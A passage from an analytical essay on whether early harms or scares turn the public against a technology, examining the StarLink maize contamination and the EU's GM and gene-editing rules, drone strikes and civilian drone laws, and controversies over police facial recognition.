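Carter and Smith (2006), in *Estimating the Market Effect of a Food Scare*, measured the effect on maize prices. They compared maize with sorghum, which serves almost equally well as animal feed and has no GM varieties, to separate this effect from those of weather, harvests and other influences on grain markets. The ratio of maize to sorghum prices had been stable for 25 years. In July 2000 it fell by about 15% within two weeks.

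Some of that fall came from a rise in the price of sorghum, so Carter and Smith used the earlier relationship between the two prices to forecast each one without the shock. Sorghum was about 8% above its forecast, while maize was 6.8% below (95% confidence interval 4.2% to 9.4%). The effect on maize lasted for at least a year. The crop was worth about $17 billion a year, so a fall of that size would cost farmers more than $1 billion.

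The timing of the price changes makes StarLink a doubtful example of consumer panic. Prices moved two months before the Washington Post story, which had at most a small effect that disappeared within two weeks. Carter and Smith think that traders had already realised that contamination was likely. Japan had been testing since April, and buyers who would accept no StarLink at all accounted for up to a quarter of demand for American maize. If this is right, the loss came mainly from those buyers' purchasing rules. The evidence is circumstantial, however, because no one has identified the news that reached traders in mid-July, and sorghum prices rose a week before maize prices fell.

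GM crops continued to spread after StarLink. Carter and Smith report that the four main ones covered 4 million acres worldwide in 1995 and 222 million in 2005. Han and Garcia (2015) count at least ten cases of GM maize contamination in the United States, of which StarLink was the first and best known. They also cite a study in which a similar case in rice had a significant but brief effect on prices.

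### Why Europe and the United States differed

Americans also read about the monarch butterfly, which is far more familiar to them than to Europeans. Yet American opinion had changed little since 1997, according to surveys cited in a lecture at the weeds conference of BCPC (1999), a British crop-science organisation. About 75% of consumers expected to benefit from biotechnology within five years, and 77% said they were likely to buy a product modified to need less pesticide. The surveys came from the International Food Information Council, a group that food companies fund, and asked about attractive products. The lecture's European figure, 44% who considered genetic engineering a serious risk, came from a different question asked in 1995, so comparing it with the American figures can't give a precise measure of the gap in opinion.

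Trust in regulators is the most common explanation. Britain had just learned that official assurances about beef were wrong, and the United States had no comparable failure. But BSE alone can't explain the rejection, because the crisis began years before 1996 and British shoppers accepted GM cheese for much of that time. StarLink was also a failure of American regulation, since the agency's licence required feed to be kept separate from food and the grain system could not do this, yet it did not lead Americans to reject GM food.

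Others point to how little consumers stood to gain. Most early GM crops resisted insects or herbicides, which helped farmers and seed companies but gave shoppers no obvious reason to prefer them. Data from Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion survey, fit this account. Some respondents seemed to weigh risks against benefits, but others appeared to reject GM food because they saw no benefit, and their view of the risk had little influence. In medicine, by contrast, diabetics have long used human insulin from genetically modified microorganisms, an example also given in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026). *Mass media framing of biotechnology* (Marks et al., 2007) cites research in which press coverage was favourable to medical biotechnology while coverage of agricultural biotechnology became more negative in the late 1990s. The judgement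 on food apparently did not pass to medicine, as the argument's second premise would require.

The weakness of this explanation is that American shoppers gained no more from insect-resistant maize than Europeans did. But Americans had less chance to refuse it, because their law did not require a label on GM food. Their purchases are therefore poor evidence that they approved of it.

Campaigns affected the timing and volume of the British debate. The Daily Mail and the Express were competing for readers and tried to outdo each other in opposing GM food, and Greenpeace left four tonnes of GM soya outside the prime minister's house. But newspapers can't create a scare at will. Durant and Lindsey recall that the Sunday Times once campaigned alone against the accepted scientific view of AIDS and failed. In their account, the campaign against GM food succeeded because public opinion had been moving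 away from government policy since 1996.

Trade interests explain governments' behaviour better than shoppers' behaviour. The United States supplied about 65% of world maize exports, so its farmers and officials had much to lose from foreign restrictions. In 2003 it brought a case against the EU at the World Trade Organization. The EU cited StarLink in reply, as evidence that countries needed rules for authorising and tracing GM crops. Trade also affected opinion more directly. Exporters did not separate modified from ordinary soya, so European consumers lost the choice they had had with tomato paste.

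Probably no single one of these explanations accounts for the difference. Low trust made Europeans receptive to a warning, and the mixed soya gave them a grievance unrelated to the rat study. The lack of benefit explains why so few people wanted the products back after the alarm had passed.

### Edited plants and the law of 2001

European law has changed much more slowly than the perception of risk. The EU adopted its current legislation on GM organisms in 2001, before newer methods allowed breeders to make precise changes to a plant's own DNA, often without adding a gene from another species. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that the 2001 law also covered organisms produced by these methods. The rules for GM crops therefore applied to plants that were not involved in the 1999 scare.

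The EU has now partly separated edited plants from GM plants in law. According to the European Commission, the new rules for edited plants entered into force on 16 July 2026 and will apply from 17 July 2028. The European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026) describes two categories. Category 1 plants have a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced, and they are exempt from GM law. Category 2 plants have more complex changes and still need a risk assessment, an authorisation and a label, and member states may ban their cultivation.

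Some details of the reform recall the earlier dispute. However small the change to its DNA, a plant can't enter category 1 if it tolerates herbicides or produces a known insecticide, the two traits that dominated the first GM crops. Organic farmers may not use plants from either category. The labelling requirement for category 1 applies to seed and other planting material, which helps farmers choose but does little for shoppers, who objected in the 1990s to eating modified food without knowing it. The reform also leaves out farm animals and microorganisms, as Regnault-Roger and colleagues point out.

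Opponents are already challenging the rules in court. *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules*, by GMWatch, which campaigns against GM crops, reports that the Slovak government and a German association of organic plant breeders filed separate cases, which the EU's courts published in September 2026. England, which sets its own rules now that it has left the EU, faces a similar dispute. *Gene-editing regulations face High Court remedy hearing* (Case, 2026) reports that a judge had ruled against ministers and that the court would consider in November what should happen to the regulations.

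### What a scare needs if it does not need an injury

The first premise seems to require a claim of harm that people find believable, but it does not require a proven injury. In Britain, BSE had made such claims believable before Pusztai appeared on television. Officials had recently been wrong about a danger in ordinary food whose effects took years to appear, so the absence of known victims of GM food was not very reassuring.

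The claim must also go unrefuted long enough to spread. The Royal Society published its review in June 1999, ten months after the broadcast and four months after the front-page coverage, by which time food companies were already withdrawing GM ingredients. They could do this without believing Pusztai, because ordinary soya was available, customers were complaining, and no shopper would miss the modified kind. Giving up modified insulin would have been a much harder decision for a hospital.

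GM food is much weaker evidence for the popular argument that one early event turns the public against a technology. The supermarket chain Iceland withdrew GM ingredients four months before Pusztai's broadcast, and the arrival of unlabelled soya probably did more to create opposition than his rat experiment. Because all of these conditions occurred in Britain within three years, the British case can't show which of them were necessary for a scare.

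## Drones: whether military use counts against civilian use

American drones had killed at least 2,800 people in covert strikes by late 2012, when civilian drones were still uncommon. By contrast, nobody showed that GM food had injured a consumer. The argument's second premise is that people carry their judgement of a harmful use over to harmless ones, and if that is generally true, it should be easy to see with drones.

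### How drones became known as weapons

The Predator was originally an unarmed reconnaissance aircraft. General John Jumper announced in May 2000 that the US Air Force would arm it, but according to Air & Space Magazine's *Hellfire Meets Predator*, only the defence trade press noticed, and hardly anyone outside the military knew what a Predator was. Engineers chose the Hellfire, a 98-pound anti-tank missile, because it was light and the Army already had thousands. Armed Predators were flying over Afghanistan within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001.

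The first drone strike away from a conventional battlefield came on 3 November 2002, when a Predator killed six men in a car in Yemen, one of them an American citizen. Airwars' *'OK, fine. Shoot him.'* (2012) reports that newspapers had the details within days and a senior defence official discussed the attack on television. Officials then avoided the subject in public for years. CNAS (2016), a Washington think tank, puts the number of strikes in Yemen, Somalia and Pakistan since 2002 at about 574.

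Most Americans approved of these strikes. Pew Research Center's *Public Continues to Back U.S. Drone Attacks* (2015) reports 56% approval in February 2013 and 58% in May 2015, though disapproval rose from 26% to 35% as fewer people were undecided. The strikes were much less popular abroad. In an earlier Pew survey, described in HeraldNet's *Survey: U.S. drone program unpopular overseas*, more than half of the public disapproved in 17 of 21 countries.

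The United States is a weaker test than it first appears of whether military use counts against civilian use, because Americans who approve of killing terrorists with drones have no reason to think worse of crop-spraying drones as a result. Countries that opposed drone strikes would be a better test, but nearly all the early research on attitudes to civilian drones was North American.

### The filibuster and the laws of 2013

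In early 2013 Americans began to argue about drone strikes inside the United States. The attorney general, Eric Holder, had written to Senator Rand Paul that the president could conceivably, in extraordinary circumstances, authorise lethal force against a citizen on American soil. On 6 March Paul spoke for almost thirteen hours to delay John Brennan's appointment as head of the CIA. He imagined the government killing Americans in a San Francisco cafe or a Houston restaurant (*Brennan Nomination*, Congressional Record, 2013).

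In his 2013 filibuster, Senator Rand Paul was defending the right to a trial, and he would presumably have objected just as strongly to killings by sniper. Kiely (2013), in *Rand Paul Exaggerates His Filibuster 'Victory'*, notes that Attorney General Eric Holder had already conceded the point at a hearing that morning, in an answer that covered drones, guns "or whatever else". But Paul talked about drones all day, and that was the part of the speech that reached the public.

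Some local politicians had begun to restrict drones a month earlier. Charlottesville, Virginia, passed a two-year moratorium on 4 February. Three days later, Seattle's mayor cancelled the city's police drone programme, the same day Brennan defended the overseas strikes before a Senate committee. According to HeraldNet's *Mayor ends Seattle police drone efforts*, the police had bought two small camera drones with a federal grant but had not yet used them. Residents had protested at a council meeting the day before, and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) objected that the police had consulted nobody. The council's draft rules would have banned general surveillance but allowed the police to use face-recognition software. The mayor promised to return the drones to the seller, but MuckRock's *A year later, Seattle police still have their two drones* (2014) reports that the police still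 had them more than a year later.

Virginia became the first state to pass a drone law. The bills originally required police to get a warrant before flying a drone. The Associated Press' *Virginia Senate panel backs moratorium on drones* explains that police groups fought this, so legislators decided to study the matter and ban police drones in the meantime, a much broader restriction than the warrant requirement.

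The Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to place a moratorium on the use of unmanned aircraft* (2013) barred law enforcement and regulatory agencies from using drones until July 2015, with exceptions for missing children and urgent rescues. It allowed the National Guard to survey floods and wildfires, and did not restrict university research, companies or hobbyists. The law illustrates separability, which is how easily the public and the law can tell a harmful use from a harmless one and restrict only the first. When the moratorium ended, Virginia replaced it with permanent limits on police drones. The Tenth Amendment Center (2015), a group that campaigns against federal power, welcomed the new limits.

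Other states soon followed. The California State Assembly's *Appendix* lists 43 states where legislators introduced drone bills in 2013 and 13 that passed laws. Nine of the 13 restricted drones, mostly by requiring warrants. The other four spent money to attract the industry, including $4 million in Nevada. Idaho's legislators required warrants and also passed a resolution praising the benefits of a drone industry.

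### Whether the strikes caused the laws

The laws show some signs of the military debate. Virginia banned weaponised drones without exception, and Oregon made it a crime to mount a weapon on one, although the drones Seattle's police had wanted would have carried only cameras. Six states also required a warrant for drone surveillance of public places, which the Constitution does not require, as ACLU of Texas (2013) notes. These laws did not apply to cameras in police helicopters. The military image of drones may explain the difference. But small drones are also far cheaper to fly than helicopters, so police could use them to watch many more people, which is a good reason for stricter rules even if nobody had ever armed a drone.

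The same ACLU review gives a simpler explanation for the timing. Congress had recently ordered the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to open American airspace to more drones, and 2013 was the first full legislative session after that order. The vast majority of the roughly 96 bills concerned privacy. Some laws also had local causes. Texas restricted private drones after an environmental activist caught a meat plant dumping blood into a river, according to *A Drone by Any Other Name* (PytlikZillig, Duncan and colleagues, 2018).

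Monmouth University Poll (2012), taken about nine months before the filibuster, found 80% support for search and rescue by drone, 64% for border patrol and 23% for issuing speeding tickets. Monmouth University Poll (2013), taken about five months after it, found 83%, 62% and 21%. These changes are all within the margin of error for a difference between the two polls, which is about 3.9 points (the square root of 2.4² + 3.1²). The share who said they would be very concerned about their own privacy rose from 42% to 49%, which is more than chance would easily explain. Opposition to border patrol and speeding tickets also rose by five or six points, as undecided people took sides. Part of that may come from a change of method, because the first poll used recorded questions for some interviews and the second used only live interviewers.

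The polls also suggest that people objected to armed drones less than the premise implies. In 2013, 52% supported letting police use armed drones in hostage situations, and 44% supported armed drones on the border, but 76% wanted police to get a warrant before using any drone. Americans seem to have worried mainly about who would be watching them, and the debate over drone strikes probably added to that worry by making people think about government power.

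The 2012 poll compared people who had heard at least something about military drones with people who had heard little or nothing. The first group was more likely to support using drones for rescue (84% versus 76%) and border patrol (68% versus 60%), but much more likely to oppose using them to issue speeding tickets (77% versus 54%). If knowing about military drones had turned people against drones in general, the first group should have been less favourable to all three uses. However, people who follow the news also differ in other ways, and the question was about military surveillance drones, not missile strikes.

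### The attempt to rename drones

The drone industry took seriously the risk that people would associate civilian drones with military ones. Its American trade association held a workshop on "Dealing with the 'D' Word", and companies asked journalists to write "unmanned aerial vehicle" (UAV) or "unmanned aircraft system" (UAS). Stanley (2013), in *"Drones" vs "UAVs"*, explains that the ACLU kept the word "drones" because readers would understand it. Vice's *They're Drones, Get Over It* quotes Senator Jay Rockefeller as saying it was "fairly simple" to separate military and commercial drones in one's mind.

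European officials had a similar plan. *Domesticating the Drone* (Boucher, 2014) follows the European Commission's consultations from 2009 to a 2013 roadmap for letting civilian drones into ordinary airspace. According to the roadmap, citizens saw drones as "killing machines". It proposed to "give to the citizens a different vision" and advised the industry to emphasise humanitarian work and tests for airborne toxins, and to talk less about security.

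Boucher, who worked at the Commission's research centre, objects that this hid one of the reasons for developing civilian drones. Experts at the 2009 hearing had said that military sales alone would not cover the cost of developing unmanned aircraft, so a civilian market would help pay for it. In a later document, the Commission expected armed forces to earn money and gain flying experience by doing civilian work. Britain's Ministry of Defence hoped to adopt commercial inventions. So officials were encouraging the connection between military and civilian drones among themselves while planning to play it down in public.

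Boucher compares this with the way companies introduced GM food in the 1990s, with too little discussion beforehand, and warns that concealment may provoke the opposition it is meant to prevent. The evidence for that warning is thin, consisting mostly of embarrassing articles, such as one that opened with a chief executive begging the reporter not to say "drone". But the case for openness doesn't depend on the warning. If officials expect civilian sales to strengthen the military industry, citizens who object to military drones have a reason to care about civilian ones, and they can't act on it if nobody tells them about the expected link.

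The connection Boucher described has since become obvious, as both armies in Ukraine have used large numbers of cheap commercial drones to find targets and drop explosives.

### Whether the word matters

PytlikZillig and colleagues tested the industry's theory directly. They recruited 877 Americans through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks, 576 of them in late 2014 and 301 a year later. Each person read a short scenario about an organisation exploring a use for the technology. The researchers varied five things at random:

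- the name (drone, aerial robot, UAV or UAS)
- the purpose (environmental, economic or security)
- the user (the government or a private company)
- how far the aircraft flew itself
- whether the scenario spoke of promoting something good or preventing something bad

This gave 144 versions. Participants rated their support on a seven-point scale. The table shows how much each change altered the average rating, with the other features held constant.

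| Change in the scenario | Change in support |
|---|---|
| "Aerial robot" instead of "drone" | +0.09 (not significant) |
| "UAV" instead of "drone" | +0.04 (not significant) |
| "UAS" instead of "drone" | −0.18 (not significant) |
| Fully instead of partly autonomous | −0.04 (not significant) |
| Promoting a benefit instead of preventing a harm | −0.23 |
| A company instead of the government | −0.26 |
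| Economic instead of environmental purpose | −0.58 |
| Security instead of environmental purpose | −1.36 |

The word "drone" did not lower support. Given the sample size, the best alternative name could plausibly have raised support by about 0.4 points at most, less than a third of the difference between a security and an environmental purpose. The new names were also unfamiliar, with only 37% of respondents having heard of a UAS, compared with 92% for drones.

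Trust in the drone's user was strongly linked to support. With other factors held constant, people who rated the user one standard deviation more trustworthy gave about half a point more support. This is weaker evidence than the results in the table, because the researchers measured trust rather than assigning it at random. People who already like a project may trust those running it for that reason.

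The experiment has a more serious limitation as a test of the second premise. If people think of missile strikes whenever they read about an unmanned aircraft, whatever its name, the association would have lowered support equally in all four groups, and comparing the names would not reveal it. A direct test would remind half of the participants of a strike before asking about civilian uses. Any such effect can't have been overwhelming, though, since about 70% of those who read an environmental scenario supported it. The volunteers were also more liberal than conservative on average and did not represent the country.

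### Which uses people accept

In national surveys, acceptance of drones depends heavily on the use. UNLV's *Public Attitudes About Aerial Drones* (2014) found support of 93% for search and rescue, 87% for mapping climate and geology, 43% for monitoring crowds and 42% for delivering packages to homes. Of its respondents, 91% had heard of military drones. In a national study described in Fortune's *Why Americans love drones* (2013), 57% supported using drones for any application, but nearly 88% supported search and rescue. People are evidently more cautious about drones in general than about a particular job they can picture.

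National polls show more support for border patrol drones than for delivery drones, almost the reverse of what we would expect if people judged civilian drones by their resemblance to military ones. Border patrol and hunting for fugitives each had more than 60% support in Monmouth's polls, while home delivery had less than half in the UNLV survey. PytlikZillig and colleagues did find that security was the least popular purpose, but their scenario had drones actively looking for illegal activity, which is closer to the general surveillance that people disliked in other surveys. A better explanation for the ranking is that people accept a drone when the benefit is large and the drone doesn't bother them, as with a rescue drone. A drone carrying someone else's shopping over their garden intrudes on them for little benefit.

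Acceptance of drone delivery may rise once people have used it. Virginia Tech researchers surveyed Christiansburg, a Virginia town where the company Wing had been delivering packages by drone since 2019. SciTechDaily reports that 87% of respondents felt positive about drone delivery, compared with no more than 51% in other surveys. The university had an interest in the result because it had helped run the trials, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply.

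British opinion also seems to have improved. NATS's *Public support for drones in the UK reaches new heights* (2025) reports 86% support for drones in emergency response, up from 76% a year earlier, and 58% for deliveries. In 2021, only 29% thought the benefits of drones outweighed the negatives. The 2021 question was more general, and the American figures show that people answer general questions less favourably than specific ones, so the improvement since 2021 is smaller than it looks. But support for emergency use rose between 2024 and 2025, while people were seeing drones used against soldiers in Ukraine.

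### How far civilian drones have spread

Civilian drone use has grown under rules that have little to do with military use. Until August 2016, an American company needed individual permission to fly a drone. The FAA then allowed anyone who passed a knowledge test to fly a drone weighing less than 55 pounds for business, normally below 400 feet and within sight. *Current Unmanned Aircraft State Law Landscape*, by ASSURE, a group of universities that studies drones for the FAA, reports more than 1.1 million registered recreational drones. It also counts at least 44 states that have passed drone laws since 2013, as drone use was growing.

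Police departments took up drones too, despite the warrant laws. Chula Vista in California began sending them to emergency calls in 2018, and many other departments have copied it. Drone delivery has spread more slowly. Virginia Tech's *Perspectives on drone delivery* describes small trials in a handful of communities, usually under tight restrictions. The main obstacle was practical, since delivery drones must fly out of their operators' sight, which the 2016 rules allowed only with special permission. Walmart announced in June 2025 that it would extend drone delivery to 100 more stores, and two months later the FAA proposed rules that would make out-of-sight flights routine.

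### Gatwick and the airports

Civilian drones have also caused alarm. Shortly before Christmas 2018, Gatwick, Britain's second-busiest airport, closed for more than a day after reports of drones near the runway. The police never found a culprit or a drone, and a senior officer said that there might not have been one. The incident may therefore have been deliberate misuse or a false alarm, but either way the closure disrupted the journeys of over 100,000 passengers and cost airlines money.

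Within three months of the Gatwick closure, the British government had greatly enlarged the area around airports in which drones could not fly. But it had already banned flights close to airports earlier in 2018, passed a law requiring owners to register, and consulted on further limits. The closure therefore mostly strengthened rules that already existed or were being planned. Strict rules had also been proposed for Europe as a whole before the closure. The 2013 roadmap that Boucher criticises called for licensed pilots, approved operators and safety standards as high as those for ordinary aircraft.

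The best evidence of what shaped the civilian drone rules is their content. Limits on height, weight and distance from airports protect other aircraft and people on the ground, and would make sense even if drones had never been armed. Warrant requirements protect privacy. Only the bans on weaponised drones respond directly to military use, and they do not restrict surveyors or farmers. Airport incidents therefore shaped the civilian rules more than military strikes did, although aviation regulators' ordinary concern with collisions probably mattered more than either.

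Military use can lead governments to restrict civilian drones even if public opinion of them does not change. In September 2025 drone sightings closed Copenhagen airport for several hours, and Danish officials suspected a hostile state. Denmark then banned all civilian drone flights for most of a week while it hosted European leaders, so that the police would not mistake a lawful drone for an enemy one. In December 2025 the American communications regulator stopped approving new models of foreign-made drones on national security grounds, because officials did not trust the countries that made them. The decision affected farmers and photographers as well as the police.

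## Facial recognition: whether people reject the technology or particular uses

Denmark's temporary ban on civilian drones shows that separability depends on being able both to tell harmful uses from harmless ones and to restrict only the harmful ones. Danish officials knew that most drone pilots were harmless, but they had no practical way to ground only those who weren't.

If separability is high, people can condemn the harmful use and keep the rest, so the argument's second premise should usually fail. Facial recognition is a good test. Software measures a face in a picture and compares the result with stored faces, and the same method can unlock a phone or pick a suspect out of a crowd. Bowyer (2004), in *Face Recognition Technology*, distinguishes verification, which checks whether someone is who they claim to be, from the harder task of comparing an unknown face with everyone on a list,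 usually called identification.

A trial at Palm Beach airport in Florida shows why identification is harder than unlocking a phone, where the owner can enter a passcode if recognition fails. The system captured about 10,000 face images a day, recognised volunteers on its list in 47% of their images, and raised false alarms for about 0.4% of all images, or 40 a day. If one image a day showed someone the police wanted, the system would raise an average of 0.47 correct alarms a day alongside the 40 false ones, so only about one alarm in 86 would be right.

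### The Super Bowl crowd of 2001

On 28 January 2001, police in Tampa, Florida, scanned the faces of the crowd arriving for the Super Bowl. The Register's *Feds use biometrics against Super Bowl fans* (2001) reports that cameras at the turnstiles photographed everyone for comparison with pictures of known offenders, and that nobody told the fans. The police made 19 matches in a crowd of 100,000, none of them to a serious criminal, according to the Los Angeles Times (2001). Within days, the ACLU (2001) called for public hearings on what critics were calling the "Snooper Bowl".

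According to Longreads, Joseph Atick, who ran a rival supplier called Visionics, thought the fiasco had doomed the industry. Yet in June Visionics installed a free system on the police cameras in Ybor City, a nightlife district of Tampa. *The Tampa "Smart CCTV" Experiment* (Gates, 2010) describes protesters in gas masks with bar codes stuck to their foreheads. Dick Armey, the Republican House majority leader, sided with the ACLU and asked for congressional hearings. The hearings took place in October, a month after the 11 September attacks, and dealt with how quickly airports and border posts could install the technology.

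Two weeks after the attacks, 86% of Americans in a Harris poll approved of using facial recognition to spot terrorists, according to the Los Angeles Times' *One Last City Is Scanning for Faces in the Crowd*. Bowyer reports that support was still 81% six months later.

These polls can't show that the attacks changed many minds, although the attacks are the obvious explanation for why the Super Bowl scan had so little lasting effect. There are no earlier figures to compare with either result, and the question was about suspected terrorists. A person could approve of scanning for hijackers and still object to scanning football fans for pickpockets.

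Other explanations probably mattered too. The scan led to no arrests, so newspapers had no wrongly accused fan to interview. Few people knew of a civilian use they could reject in protest, although *Super Bowl Surveillance* (Woodward, 2001) lists several, including casino security and checks for duplicate driving licences. The technology also worked badly. Documents obtained by the ACLU show that Tampa's police stopped using the Ybor City system within two months. The police formally abandoned it in August 2003, having never identified a wanted person with it. A police spokesman blamed the lack of arrests and denied that privacy was the reason. Gates thinks the bad publicity contributed, because the police needed a dramatic arrest to justify the cameras and never got one.

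The outcry did not keep facial recognition out of policing, even in Tampa, where the outcry began. The city's police soon used the technology less conspicuously. By 2010 they were photographing drivers at traffic stops and comparing the pictures with 7.5 million mugshots, which had led to more than 500 arrests, according to the IAPP (2010), an association of privacy professionals.

### San Francisco's ban

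In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru gave opponents of facial recognition a new argument. They tested commercial software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph, and found error rates of up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women but no more than 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. A 2019 paper by Buolamwini and Deborah Raji found a similar result for Amazon's Rekognition software, according to TechRadar's *Amazon forbids police from using its facial recognition tech*. Guessing someone's sex is a different task from identifying them, so neither result shows how often police would identify the wrong person. But in December 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology reported that many face-matching programs also produced more false matches for Black and Asian faces than for white ones.

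San Francisco's legislators objected to surveillance itself as well as to racial injustice. In May 2019 the city became the first in the United States to ban its own departments, including the police, from using facial recognition. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Acquisition of Surveillance Technology* (2019) also barred departments from obtaining or keeping the technology, or using any information from it. The ban did not apply to businesses, residents or federally regulated facilities at the airport and port. The district attorney and sheriff could exempt their investigations by certifying in writing that they needed the technology.

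San Francisco's ban on facial recognition had little effect on the police because they had stopped testing the technology in 2017, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Use of facial recognition technology banned in San Francisco*. *San Francisco Bans Facial-Recognition Tools for Its Police and Other City Departments* (Mehrotra, 2019) traces the city's review of surveillance to the false arrest of a driver named Denise Green, which resulted from an error by a number-plate reader, not by facial recognition.

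The law defined facial recognition to include verifying a person's identity as well as identifying a stranger. City staff soon realised that this made their iPhones illegal, even with face unlocking switched off, according to Techdirt's *San Francisco Amends Facial Recognition Ban* (2019). In December the board passed an amendment, *Acquisition, Retention, and Use of Surveillance Technology* (2019), which lets departments have a device with built-in facial recognition if they need its other functions, can't delete the feature and don't use it. City workers still have to unlock their phones with a passcode, because the law bans face unlocking, a harmless use, along with the harmful one.

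### Clearview, Robert Williams and the company halts

In January 2020 The New York Times revealed that a company called Clearview AI had copied about three billion photographs from Facebook, YouTube and other websites and was selling searches of them to police. This made the uses harder to separate, because a holiday photo posted online could now help an officer identify a stranger. The ACLU sued the company in Illinois, where state law requires consent before a company collects measurements of someone's face. Under a 2022 settlement, Clearview stopped offering its database to most private businesses in the United States, but it could still sell to police outside Illinois.

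In the same month as the Clearview story, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his family on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. Software had matched an image from the shop's camera to his old driving licence photograph. A security contractor who had not witnessed the theft then picked him out of a set of photographs, and the police held him for about 30 hours. The software made a mistake, but the police also treated a lead as an identification. In 2024 Detroit settled Williams's lawsuit. The police kept the technology, but the city agreed that they would not arrest anyone based on a facial recognition match alone.

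Three large companies restricted their own products in June 2020.

| Company | Date | What it halted | What it left alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 8 June | Its general-purpose facial recognition and analysis software, for all customers | Any more specialised product |
| Amazon | 10 June | Police use of Rekognition, for one year | Use by other customers, including groups that look for missing children and trafficking victims |
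| Microsoft | 11 June | Sales to American police departments until a national law is in place | Sales to other customers |

These halts were narrower than the headlines suggested. Microsoft was not selling the technology to American police departments at the time, according to Asians in Tech's *Major players pull out of selling facial recognition technology* (2020), so it gave up no current business. Amazon extended its halt in May 2021 until further notice, but it had not said whether federal agencies such as the FBI could still buy Rekognition (AI Business, 2021). IBM signed a contract in 2023 to build a biometric system for the British government that included face matching. Other companies had supplied the software in the Williams case, so none of the three halts would have prevented his arrest.

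Some critics also thought a pause was the wrong remedy. More accurate software would satisfy people who object to errors but would be more threatening to people who object to surveillance. Evan Greer of the campaign group Fight for the Future told Fortune that Amazon would spend the year improving its software, "making it even more effective as an Orwellian surveillance tool".

Williams's arrest can't have caused the halts, because newspapers first reported it on 24 June 2020, about two weeks after the companies acted. They acted during protests over the police killing of George Floyd, which did not involve facial recognition, and San Francisco's ban was already a year old. Many of the rules therefore came before the arrest was reported, whereas the popular argument is that an early harm leads to rules. The arrest became famous partly because the ACLU, which had been campaigning against Amazon's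 sales to police for two years, took up the case.

### Which uses people accept

In June 2019, a month after San Francisco's ban, Pew Research Center (2019) asked more than 4,200 American adults about several uses of facial recognition. It found that 59% thought it acceptable for the police to use the technology to assess threats in public places. Fewer accepted its use by landlords to track who enters a building (36%), by employers to record attendance (30%) or by advertisers to see how people respond to displays (15%). More people also trusted the police to use it responsibly (56%) than trusted technology companies (36%) or advertisers (18%) to do so. Black adults were less likely than white adults to trust the police to use it responsibly (43% versus 61%).

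San Francisco banned the use of facial recognition that Americans found most acceptable. The ban is therefore poor evidence that the American public had turned against the technology, although San Franciscans may have disagreed with the rest of the country.

A 2019 British survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, also asked about everyday uses. About half of respondents supported using facial recognition to unlock phones or to replace passport checks at airports. Fewer than one in ten supported shops using it to track customers or employers using it to assess job applicants.

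In November 2021, after the stories about Clearview and Williams, Pew found that 46% of Americans thought widespread police use of facial recognition would be good for society, 27% thought it would be bad and 27% were unsure. Pew had asked different questions in 2019, so the lower figure in 2021 doesn't show that support had fallen.

Some organisations dropped civilian uses of facial recognition. In November 2021 Facebook's owner, Meta, stopped recognising people in users' photographs and deleted more than a billion face templates. It cited public concern, though it had also agreed to pay $650 million to settle a lawsuit under the Illinois law. In February 2022 the American tax agency dropped a plan to require face verification for online access to tax records. Less than two weeks earlier its contractor, ID.me, had admitted that it also used identification, comparing faces with a larger database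 to detect fraud, which gave people less reason to accept verification.

### Looser bans and wider use

In July 2021, Virginia barred local police from using facial recognition without the legislature's approval. A year later it let them use software that met an accuracy standard, but not to track people live in public or to justify an arrest warrant. New Orleans banned the technology in December 2020 and allowed it for investigating violent crimes in 2022. Officials in both places cited rising crime. Both governments replaced a broad ban with a rule that treated investigation after a crime differently from live scanning.

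The distinction proved hard to enforce in New Orleans, where police received live alerts from a private camera network. EPIC, a privacy group, says this clearly broke the 2022 ordinance, but the council responded by considering a new one that would permit live scanning. The Fulcrum reports that the council withdrew the proposal on 21 August 2025, after months of local opposition, but might bring back an edited version. San Francisco kept its ban, but The Washington Post reported in 2024 that the city's officers had asked neighbouring police forces to run searches for them.

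The European Union's AI Act distinguishes between uses in more detail. Since February 2025 it has banned police from using live facial recognition to identify people in public places, with three exceptions: searching for missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction, preventing a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, and finding suspects in serious crimes. Police normally need permission from a court or an independent authority first. The ban does not cover verification, and the act allows searches of recorded footage under conditions. The act also bans anyone from building a facial recognition database by indiscriminately scraping pictures from the internet, as Clearview did.

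Elsewhere the technology spread quickly. By 2025, security at more than 200 American airports was comparing travellers' faces with their identity documents, though travellers could decline. In August 2025 the British government announced ten vans with live facial recognition for seven police forces.

Immigration enforcement has become one of the most disputed uses of facial recognition in the United States. Agents of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) carry a phone app, Mobile Fortify, that scans a person's face and searches several government databases. *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* (Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed, 2026) describes its use during an enforcement campaign in Minnesota. The City of Minneapolis estimates that the campaign led to 4,000 arrests, including arrests made without a face scan. *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox,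 2026) reports that ICE plans to give an app that checks immigration status to potentially more than a thousand other agencies. Some local police already had access by June, according to *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (Anderson, 2026).

### Whether convenience makes police use normal

One interpretation of this history is that a technology is protected when people can reject one use and keep another. They can object to police scanning and still unlock their phones with their faces, so a policing scandal doesn't lead them to reject facial recognition as a whole. Another is that the convenient use makes the contested one seem normal, because people who scan their own faces dozens of times a day stop finding it strange when the police do it.

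The surveys support the view that people reject particular uses rather than the technology itself, since answers varied widely by user and purpose. There is much less evidence that the convenience of consumer uses changes opinions about police use. Route Fifty's *More than Half of Americans Trust Law Enforcement to Use Facial Recognition* (2019) presents Pew's results as a sign that Americans "continue to warm" to the technology, but VentureBeat notes that this was Pew's first survey on the subject, so it can't show a trend. The Harris poll found 86% support sixteen years before Apple sold a phone with face unlock. Fear of terrorism was apparently enough to make police use acceptable, at least for finding terrorists.

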